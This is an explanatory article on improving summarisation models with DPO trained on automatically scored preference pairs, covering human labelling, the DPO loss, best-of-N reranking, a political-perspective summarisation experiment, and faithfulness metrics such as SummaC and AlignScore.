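# Training summarisation models with DPO on self-generated, reranked preference pairs, and when this beats human labels

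## Human preference labels and how DPO uses them

In automatic summarisation, a computer program writes a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Today the program is usually a language model, a neural network that writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Developers often improve a summarisation model by training it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two summaries of the same document, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The pairs can be labelled by people or by a program. In the automated version, the model generates several candidate summaries, an automatic scorer scores them, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring candidate become the pair. The model trains on these synthetic preferences, generates new candidates, and the process repeats. Direct preference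 optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), can train a model on either kind of pair. Whether synthetic pairs can replace human-labelled ones depends largely on how good the scorer is and on which quality of a summary developers want to improve.

### What makes a summary good

Faithfulness and coverage both concern a summary's content. Faithfulness is the degree to which the summary contains only what the source supports, and coverage is the share of the source's key points that it includes. Readers also want a summary to be short and to read well.

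Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call any part of a summary that the document does not support a hallucination. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as the likely rival. One model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination because it misdescribes someone the article names. Another wrote of "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic one because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. The human-written summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but this is also an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions the year. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study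 were wrong.

The more faithful of two summaries may cover less of the source, and people disagree about whether to favour faithfulness or coverage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a Reddit post by a bride who dreads shopping for her dress without a mother at her side. One summary said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote, but it also mentioned her trouble with the bridal party. The other was entirely accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

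### Why imitation is a limited teacher

The usual way to teach a model to summarise is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example summaries, known as references. For documents $x$ with reference summaries $y$, SFT adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the log-probability it assigns to each reference.

As Stiennon and colleagues point out, this objective does not distinguish between a serious mistake, such as inventing a fact, and the choice of a different synonym. It also trains the model to give probability to every reference in the data, including bad ones. During training the model continues only text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to text of a kind that training did not cover.

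Many reference summaries come from the web and were not written strictly as summaries. In the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied, the "summary" is the journalist's introductory sentence, which often contains true information that the rest of the article lacks. A model that imitates such sentences learns to add facts that are not in its source. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the highlights that the news sites printed with their articles. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave these references 5.54 on a seven-point scale, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences were 50% longer, which explained part of the gap, but they still scored 5.68 after a correction for length. The researchers read the 20 cases (out of 143) in which these sentences scored at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point,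 and in 10 it introduced information absent from the article.

Researchers trusted reference summaries even less as models improved. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reported that model summaries beat human-written references on fluency and factuality across a range of tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) called existing references unreliable and found that even well-paid freelance writers might not do significantly better than a model. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) scored small models against references written by other language models.

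More recent evidence, however, favours human-written summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human references with summaries from five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The five datasets included very long documents, scientific text and European legislation. For each sample, three crowd workers ranked the summaries without knowing who had written them. The human references won between 66% and 90% of the pairwise comparisons. On five-point scales, they scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because older studies asked for a single overall preference, in which smooth prose can hide missing content. But their own win rates also come from overall rankings,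 so this cannot be the whole explanation. The harder datasets probably matter as well.

Good references are worth imitating, but many datasets lack them. Even with better references, SFT would not teach the model which of two summaries it might plausibly write is better.

### Sixty-five thousand comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI set out to teach this by asking people. They started with the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, about three million Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who wrote it. The team deleted nearly 20,000 duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader would understand, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They also kept only summaries of between 24 and 48 tokens, so that length would affect the judgements less. That left 123,169 posts. About two thirds of them concern relationships, which is a narrow basis for general claims about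 summarisation.

For each comparison, a labeller saw two summaries of one post. Before reading the post, the labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions listed six criteria in decreasing order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. A separate rubric for rating single summaries was stricter about accuracy, and a summary that included anything not in the post, however small, could score at most five out of seven on that measure.

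The team recruited labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, gave them paid training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest. After each batch of labels, the team retrained its models on all the labels so far, then sent out new pairs that mixed the posters' own summaries with those of older and newer models. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label.

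People agree only moderately well about which of two summaries is better, where guessing would produce 50% agreement. On pairs from one supervised model, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team mostly collected one label per pair because they preferred having more pairs to having cleaner labels. Discarding the less confident labels made their models worse. An automatic scorer meant to replace labellers is therefore already doing about as well as another person would if it matches a single human label three times in four.

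The team trained a reward model on the comparisons. It takes a post and a summary and outputs one number. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with an extra output layer, and training pushes the number for the preferred summary above the number for the other. The team then trained the summariser with reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to make summaries with high reward more likely. They reduced the reward by a penalty that grew as the summariser drifted from the SFT model, because when the penalty was too small, labellers liked the summaries less and less as optimisation went on. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

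The approach worked when used with restraint. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size. They preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length, and the largest gain was in coverage.

However, reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the method is fiddly to implement. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the TL;DR work, lists more than 20 implementation details as key.

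### From comparisons to a loss

DPO removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation with a model of how people choose.

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assigns each item a hidden number, its reward $r$. For two summaries $y_1$ and $y_2$ of a document $x$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

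$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. The OpenAI reward model is this formula fitted to the labels.

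The next ingredient is the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is high reward without too much drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy used to measure how far $\pi$ has moved. The reference model is normally the SFT model and is unrelated to reference summaries. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the summaries that $\pi$ writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

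This problem has an exact solution. Write the goal as the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, take out a factor of $-\beta$, and move the reward inside the logarithm. What remains is $-\beta$ times the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of that fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all summaries. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

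$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards summaries with higher reward. If one summary's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, the odds of the first over the second are $e$ (about 2.7) times what they are under the reference model.

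Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than $10^{225}$ strings of 48 tokens. But the formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Any reward function corresponds to a model, and a summary's reward is determined, up to a constant for each document, by how much more probable the summary is under that model than under the reference model.

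Now put this into Bradley–Terry. Both summaries have the same document, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and in the difference it cancels. The impossible sum is gone. Replace the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, write $y_w$ for the chosen summary and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and ask for the settings that make the observed choices most probable. The formula is shorter with a name for the log-ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable a summary is under the model in training than under the reference model:

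$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. It requires four probabilities per pair, two from each model, and generates no text. The penalty on drift remains, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit in the use of the reference model.

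### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. After some training, the chosen summary has a log-ratio of +2, so the model gives it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected summary has a log-ratio of −3, so the model gives it about a twentieth of the probability that the reference model does. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen summary is σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. At the start of training, when the model and its frozen reference copy were identical, both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

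With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same log-ratios give a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08. With a higher $\beta$, a smaller movement away from the reference model is enough to reach a low loss, so the trained model stays closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen summary and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the model is about the pair. In the first example the weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38, before multiplication by $\beta$. If the model had ranked the rejected summary higher by the same margin, the weight would have been about 0.62. When the researchers tried a cruder method that pushed one probability up and the other down without this weighting or a reference model, the summariser collapsed into repetition. Asked to summarise a post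 about a girlfriend who had not replied to texts, it wrote "girl" and then "when", over and over.

On TL;DR, DPO compared well with PPO, the heavier method. Rafailov and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on the OpenAI comparisons. With GPT-4 as the LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare summaries), DPO had a win rate of about 61% against the posters' summaries, while PPO reached 57% at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. OpenAI's smaller model also scored 61%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the judges and models differ. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone did not improve significantly on plain SFT, which suggests that much of what DPO learns comes from the rejected summaries.

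The labellers judged pairs from other, similarly trained models rather than that model's own output, and DPO still learned from them. The loss also uses only the order within each pair, so it treats a slight preference the same as an overwhelming one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object to this in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*.

The DPO loss needs a document, two summaries and an order between them, but the order need not come from a person. In another experiment in the original DPO paper, the model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier labelled all the preference pairs. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and made six pairs from each set of four, 150,000 in all. DPO then earned more reward than PPO for a given amount of drift, even when PPO used the classifier's reward directly. *Model-based Preference Optimization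 in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) applied the same loss to TL;DR using pairs that no person had compared, partly because human preferences often overlook factual errors.

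## The loop from start to finish in one published experiment

Training on automatically scored pairs takes seven steps:

1. Choose a scorer and test it on summaries of known quality.
2. Have the current model write several candidate summaries of each training document.
3. Score every candidate.
4. For each document, pair a higher-scoring candidate (chosen) with a lower-scoring one (rejected).
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.
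6. Go back to step 2 with the newly trained model.
7. After the last round, check the model with human raters and with a metric other than the scorer.

Steps 2 to 5 make one round. The pairs are on-policy because both summaries come from the version of the model that then trains on them.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, ran this loop on political opinion pieces. They also tested using the scorer only to pick the best of several summaries, without any training, so their results separate the benefit of selection from the benefit of training.

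### Summarising one side of an argument

The model receives about five left-leaning and about five right-leaning documents on one topic, such as student loans, and must summarise one side's view in a single sentence that begins "The Left" or "The Right". A summary can go wrong by omitting an argument, inventing one, or crediting one side with the other's argument.

Ri and colleagues measure coverage and faithfulness by counting key points. Coverage is the share of the source's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's key points that the source supports. If a source makes five points and a summary makes four, three of which come from the source, coverage is 0.6 and faithfulness is 0.75.

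The texts come from PoliSum, a dataset Deas and McKeown built earlier. Without duplicates, it has 1,816 pairs of left and right articles. The team trained on 1,716 pairs and kept 100 for testing, which gives 200 test inputs because each pair has two sides to summarise.

The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the summaries, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a somewhat larger open model from another developer, scored them. Qwen scored each summary against its source twice, using one prompt for coverage and another for faithfulness, and each score was a whole number from 1 to 5. Under the faithfulness prompt, only summaries that included all the main arguments could get a 5, so that score also partly measured coverage. The team chose Qwen after testing several models on summaries with known key points.

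The team generates nine candidates per input by default for reranking, but elsewhere calls three the base setting for DPO, so the number used for the main DPO result is less clear. They also don't explain how they combined the two scores or how many pairs they took from each document. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle these points first.

The experiment repeated the cycle of generating, scoring, pairing and training over ten "epochs", with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00005. Training took two to three days on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 8 to 12 GPU-days. If every round covered both sides of every training pair, the model wrote a total of about 100,000 summaries with three candidates per input, or about 310,000 with nine.

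### Choosing without training

For the reranking baseline, the untrained Llama model wrote nine summaries of each test input, and the team kept the one with the highest scores. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling. Stiennon and colleagues also used it and describe it as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", where "policy" means the model plus its method of choosing an output.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out exactly what the selection does to the model's output. Let $q(y)$ be the share of the model's own summaries of a document that score no higher than $y$. If ties are rare and the model seldom writes the same summary twice, the probability that best-of-N returns $y$ is approximately

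$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) \approx N\, q(y)^{N-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Picking the highest-scoring of nine candidates makes a summary at the 90th percentile of scores 3.9 times as likely to be the output as in a single draw, and a summary at the median about 28 times less likely. Much of the benefit therefore comes from removing mediocre and bad summaries.

The formula has the same form as the ideal model in the derivation of DPO, with $\log q(y)$ as the reward and $1/(N-1)$ as $\beta$. Nine candidates correspond to a $\beta$ of 1/8. Drawing more candidates lowers $\beta$, which weakens the constraint on drift. Sessa and colleagues warn that too many candidates eventually lead to gaming the scorer, where scores rise but the quality they are meant to measure does not. In the political experiment the formula is only a rough guide, because scores on a five-point scale must often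 tie.

Reranking needs no training, but it uses a lot of compute for every summary. Ri and colleagues' version generates nine candidates per document and scores each with two prompts, which takes eighteen calls to a scorer larger than the model that writes the summaries. The DPO-trained model writes one summary and needs no scorer. Reranking clearly uses less compute overall for a few hundred documents, but a service that summarises documents all day would soon save more compute with the DPO-trained model than its training used.

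Researchers are still developing methods that select among outputs at the time of use. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) splits several candidate summaries into sentences and builds the final summary from the best set, which can come from more than one candidate. With Llama-3-8B on a dataset of multi-document news, this raised AlignScore, a model-based estimate of whether a source supports a text, from 59.0 to 72.6 without retraining, but overlap with the reference summaries fell. Human raters found the assembled summaries more consistent with the source and slightly less coherent, as one might expect when sentences come from different drafts.

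Developers can also train a model for use with best-of-N selection. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning that applies the loss to the output best-of-N selects. The model then has to produce only one good summary in N attempts, so the others can vary.

### What choosing and training each added

Ri and colleagues compared reranking and DPO with plain zero-shot prompting, in which the model follows the instruction once, and with three other methods that need no training. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own summary three times. In Multi-Agent Debate, three copies of the model revise their answers over three rounds, using each other's answers. PINE alters the model's internal attention to give more weight to the target side's passages.

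Four political science undergraduates did the human evaluation. They marked the key points in the sources and the summaries and then matched them, so the human figures come from counts rather than general impressions. The team collected 75 annotations per method. When two students marked the same source, about 67% of their excerpts overlapped, compared with 24% for simulated random marking. For summaries, the overlap was 92%, compared with 65% for random marking.

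For the automatic evaluation, the team used AlignScore for faithfulness and a third language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for coverage.

| Method | Human coverage (0–1) | Human faithfulness (0–1) | Automatic coverage (1–5) | Automatic faithfulness (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.347 | 0.642 | 3.100 | 0.604 |
| Self-Refine | 0.382 | 0.625 | 3.125 | 0.580 |
| Debate | 0.375 | 0.634 | 3.080 | 0.595 |
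| PINE | 0.325 | 0.622 | 3.105 | 0.586 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 | 3.670 | 0.647 |
| DPO on reranked pairs | 0.437 | 0.724 | 3.690 | 0.685 |

Reranking alone accounts for most of the gain in coverage, with 0.063 of the 0.090 human-rated improvement and 0.570 of the 0.590 automatic one. The untrained model could already write fuller summaries, and the scorer only selected them.

Training contributed more than reranking to human-rated faithfulness, which rose by 0.031 with reranking and by another 0.051 with DPO. On AlignScore the two steps were about equal, at 0.043 and 0.038. Training may have helped more in the human ratings because it changes what the model writes, whereas reranking cannot help when all nine candidates contain an unsupported claim. Noise in the scorer may also matter, since the scorer tracked faithfulness less closely than coverage in the team's own test. Reranking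 relies on a handful of these noisy scores for each document, while training averages over thousands of pairs.

Mistral is a different model from the scorer, but it was used with the same coverage prompt, so any quirk of that prompt could have influenced both training and the automatic coverage figures. The human counts are a better guide, and they give the same order for the three main methods. The average summary contained 1.34 supported key points with zero-shot prompting, 1.54 with reranking and 1.72 with DPO. Unsupported points per summary fell from 0.77 to 0.74 and then to 0.62.

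These differences are small relative to the spread between documents. If we treat the annotations as independent, the gap in supported points between DPO and reranking is a little over one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The gap between DPO and zero-shot prompting is about two and a half standard errors. The evidence that the full loop beats plain prompting is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training beats reranking. Even if training only matched reranking, it would save nine generations and eighteen scores per document.

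Length may explain part of the coverage result, since the DPO model's summaries were about 16% longer than the reranked ones and a longer summary can cover more points. Length is a weaker explanation in the comparison with zero-shot prompting, because the DPO summaries were only 5% longer than the zero-shot ones and the reranked summaries were shorter. The faithfulness gain did not come from copying, since about 95% of the four-word sequences in the DPO summaries were absent from the source, compared with 93% for zero-shot prompting.

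The published summaries show both the improvement and its limits. For one set of left-leaning articles, about President Biden's response to the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, a reader had marked three important passages. The zero-shot summary included one of them and the DPO summary included all three. But on another topic, the DPO summary referred to "Senator Romney's decision not to convict Donald Trump", although Romney voted to convict at both of Trump's impeachment trials. The zero-shot summary of the same articles avoided this mistake and referred to Republicans in general. The DPO model's faithfulness score was 0.724, which means more than a quarter of its key points still lack support.

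### More debate, more candidates and a cruder scorer

Self-Refine and Debate generate several texts per summary, so a fair comparison should test whether they would match DPO with more generations. Ri and colleagues ran Debate with up to nine copies of the model for up to nine rounds, and Self-Refine for up to 18 rounds. Coverage improved with both methods, but faithfulness did not. With nine copies and at least four rounds, Debate had slightly better coverage than a DPO model trained with three candidates. Four such rounds require about 36 generated texts per summary, while the trained model generates one. Debate never matched the coverage of DPO with 18 candidates, and its faithfulness was lower than DPO's in every setting. Self-Refine scored below both DPO models throughout.

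Extra generations evidently help most when something other than the model that wrote them evaluates them. A model that revises its own summary can add missing arguments, which raises coverage, but each addition may also introduce an unsupported claim.

A pool of 18 candidates gave better coverage than a pool of three. The team treats the 18-candidate setting as an approximate upper bound on what DPO can gain from more candidates.

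They also replaced the Qwen scorer with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and word sequences two texts share. Reranking and DPO both scored lower at every number of candidates tested. Nothing else in the loop changed, so this is direct evidence that the choice of scorer affects the final model. It also shows that sampling more candidates does not make up for a weak scorer.

### Comparisons the experiment lacks

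The experiment doesn't show whether synthetic preferences match human ones, because the team trained no model on human-labelled pairs. They considered collecting such labels infeasible for this task. Political articles need annotators who know both sides' beliefs, and the undergraduates who did the evaluation spent about 15 minutes on each page at $22.50 an hour. The team recommends that future studies test human-curated training data. The results also cover only one task, summarising partisan arguments in one sentence, with one dataset and one writer model, so they may not apply to summaries of medical records or contracts.

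Neither the main text nor the appendix compares ten rounds with one, so the contribution of repetition is unknown. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that a model trained for one round to imitate best-of-N output becomes only as good as best-of-N from the starting model. The DPO model scored above best-of-nine, so one round of imitation cannot fully explain its performance.

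Repeating the training round is one possible explanation. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of $N$ from a model that already behaves like best-of-$N$ is equivalent to taking the best of $N^2$ from the original model. In the ideal case, two rounds with nine candidates each would match choosing the best of 81. The other possible explanation is DPO itself, which also learns from the rejected summaries and so can exceed the best-of-nine level. The team would have needed a single-round model to separate these explanations, and ideally another model trained only to imitate the best candidates. Earlier work on summarisation includes the comparison with an imitation-only model.

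### Where generate-then-rank came from

In *SimCLS*, Liu and Liu (2021) had BART, a standard summarisation model of the time, write 16 candidate summaries for each news article. A second model, trained to rank candidates by their ROUGE overlap with a reference summary, then chose one without seeing the reference. On the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, this raised ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words on a scale of 0 to 100, from 44.39 to 46.67. Always choosing the worst candidate would have scored 33.17. Always choosing the best would have scored 54.36, so the second model achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement. On one-sentence BBC summaries the gain was only about half a point, which Liu and Liu attribute to the candidates being too similar.

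In *SummaReranker*, Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022) enlarged the pool to 60 candidates by combining four ways of sampling from the model, and trained the chooser on several metrics at once. A perfect chooser would now have reached 57.70, while the real one reached 47.16. The pool held plenty of better candidates, so the chooser was the bottleneck. They also found that training the chooser on only the best and worst candidates for each document was enough. Many preference pairs use the same contrast today.

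These systems still had to write and rank a whole pool of candidate summaries for every document. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the summariser itself to rank candidates. They had found that BART assigned a higher probability to its best candidate by ROUGE than to its worst only 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. Their loss penalises the model unless a better candidate's length-adjusted log-probability exceeds a worse one's by a margin. They combined it with ordinary SFT, because a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries.

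After this training, the model ranked such pairs correctly 79.6% of the time, and its ROUGE-1 score rose from 44.29 to 47.78 with a single output per document. A second round with fresh candidates added another 0.23 points. Some reference summaries in the dataset contain the words "click here", left over from web links. BART learned the phrase from them during SFT and wrote it in 96 of its test summaries. The BRIO model never wrote it, probably because candidates with the phrase seldom scored well.

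ROUGE ties this kind of training to the reference summaries, including their faults. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) replaced ROUGE with a ranking model trained on the OpenAI comparisons. The summariser generated eight candidates for each Reddit post, and the ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament. Each of the seven matches produced one preference pair.

The team also tested whether the losing candidates are needed by fine-tuning another copy of the model on the tournament winners alone. According to the ranker, the original SFT model beat the posters' own summaries 45% of the time, the model trained on winners 65%, and the model trained on pairs about 86%. The ranker had also selected the training data, so the human judgements are stronger evidence. Human raters compared four summaries for each of 100 posts: the poster's own and one from each model. They chose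 the pair-trained model's summary 73% of the time and the winners-only model's 5% of the time. The pair-trained model wrote about a third more words, but it still led when the team compared summaries of similar length.

*RAFT* (2023) describes the winners-only approach as a loop: sample several outputs, keep the one with the highest reward, fine-tune on it and repeat. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, compared one round of this with DPO on self-generated pairs, again on Reddit posts. An LLM judge compared each system's summaries with the posters' own. RAFT had a win rate of 54%, while DPO on pairs of ordinary samples, labelled by a ranker, reached 69%. Together with the SLiC-HF result, this adds to the evidence from the original DPO paper that much of the benefit comes from contrasting better candidates with worse ones.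 It also supports the view that the political model could have beaten its reranking baseline because DPO uses rejected summaries, and not through repetition alone.

The same study tried a more careful way to choose which candidates to pair. The team drew 64 summaries of each post and accepted each with a probability that depends on its distance from the best score:

$$P(\text{accept } y) = e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

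They stopped after accepting eight summaries. With $\beta$ at 0.5, as in their main experiments, a candidate scoring one point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. A $\beta$ near zero keeps only the top-scoring candidates, relying entirely on the scorer, while a very large $\beta$ keeps almost any candidate. The aim is to train on summaries like those the ideal model would write, rather than those the starting model writes. Selecting summaries this way raised the win rate from 69% to 72%.

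In these two Reddit experiments, people no longer labelled the training pairs, but the rankers had learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons. Prompted language models then removed the need for those comparisons too. *SCURank* (2026) describes this shift and explains that ROUGE was abandoned because it measures only overlapping wording and cannot reliably separate one good summary from another. Its method ranks candidates by the units of content they share and trains a smaller model with BRIO's loss. Ri and colleagues went straight from a prompted scorer to DPO, so their training pairs required neither reference summaries nor a ranker trained on human comparisons.

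## Choosing and testing the scorer

Without human labels, the scorer alone determines which summaries the model learns to prefer, so training treats its mistakes as correct labels. To build good pairs, the scorer must rate the better of two summaries of the same document higher. Some scorers do this badly even though they look good by the usual statistics.

### How scorers work

ROUGE measures word overlap between a summary and a comparison text. ROUGE recall is the share of the comparison text's words that appear in the summary, so it tends to rise as the summary includes more. ROUGE precision is the share of the summary's words that appear in the comparison text, so it falls when the summary adds outside material. Neither version gives credit for a paraphrase. Single-word overlap also gives "the regulator sued the bank" and "the bank sued the regulator" the same score.

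Embedding metrics compare texts by meaning rather than by exact matches. A neural network turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. BERTScore compares word embeddings. SBERTScore compares sentence embeddings by finding the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, then averaging the similarities. Paraphrases can score well under these metrics, but so can sentences that the source doesn't support. For example, "The company will close the plant" contradicts "The company will not close the plant" but is close to it in topic and wording.

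Entailment metrics test support more directly. They use a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to apply such models to summaries failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which reranking summaries with an NLI model led to more factual errors, and another in which NLI models detected inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy. It attributes these failures to a mismatch in length, since NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences and the earlier researchers had given them whole documents.

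SummaC therefore compares sentences. In one example, the document has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. Given both texts whole, the NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. For individual sentences, it gave these probabilities:

| | Document sentence 1 | Document sentence 2 | Document sentence 3 | Document sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
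| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest number in each row (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, which gives 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the score to 0.985. Deleting a supported sentence as well would barely change it, because the metric does not measure coverage. A second version, SummaC-Conv, sorts each row's numbers into 50 bins and applies learned weights to the counts, so a single stray high value matters less.

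AlignScore works on longer passages. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores every summary sentence against every chunk, and averages each sentence's best score (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024). Its model was trained on seven kinds of data, including NLI, fact verification and paraphrases.

A claim may also depend on several source sentences. To train a checker for such cases, *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write documents in which each fact follows only from two sentences together, and then versions with one of the two missing. The resulting 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy across ten fact-checking datasets at about 1/400 of the cost.

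*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes the three steps of a question-answering metric. One model writes questions whose answers are names and key phrases in the summary, another model answers them from the source, and the score is the similarity between the two sets of answers. This tests the summary's faithfulness. Writing the questions from the source instead tests its coverage. These metrics show which detail is wrong, but they take a lot of compute.

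Atomic-fact checking splits a summary into its smallest claims and checks each one. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary sentence says that airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control but experts disagree. This contains four claims: what the airlines say about weather, what they say about labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. The expert in the source accepts the excuse about weather, so the claim that experts disagree about weather is false. Checking at this level takes a lot of computation. Biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. The MiniCheck model did not need the splitting step to perform as well as GPT-4.

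In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) check whether the source supports each grammatical relation between two words. They define a sentence as non-factual if even one relation is unsupported. But scoring a sentence by its worst relation proved very unstable, so they averaged over the relations instead. Many other scorers also average, so one serious error in a long summary may barely lower its score.

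An LLM judge needs only a prompt, not special training. It can score coverage as easily as faithfulness, whereas most entailment metrics measure only faithfulness.

### A test on summaries of known quality

Ri and colleagues tested scorers on summaries they had constructed to have known coverage and faithfulness. Five graduate students each read ten multi-document political articles and highlighted the passages that carried the main arguments. A language model condensed each passage into a one-line key point. The team created false points by having the model reverse true ones and by borrowing arguments from the opposing side. They then built the summaries from different mixtures of true and false points.

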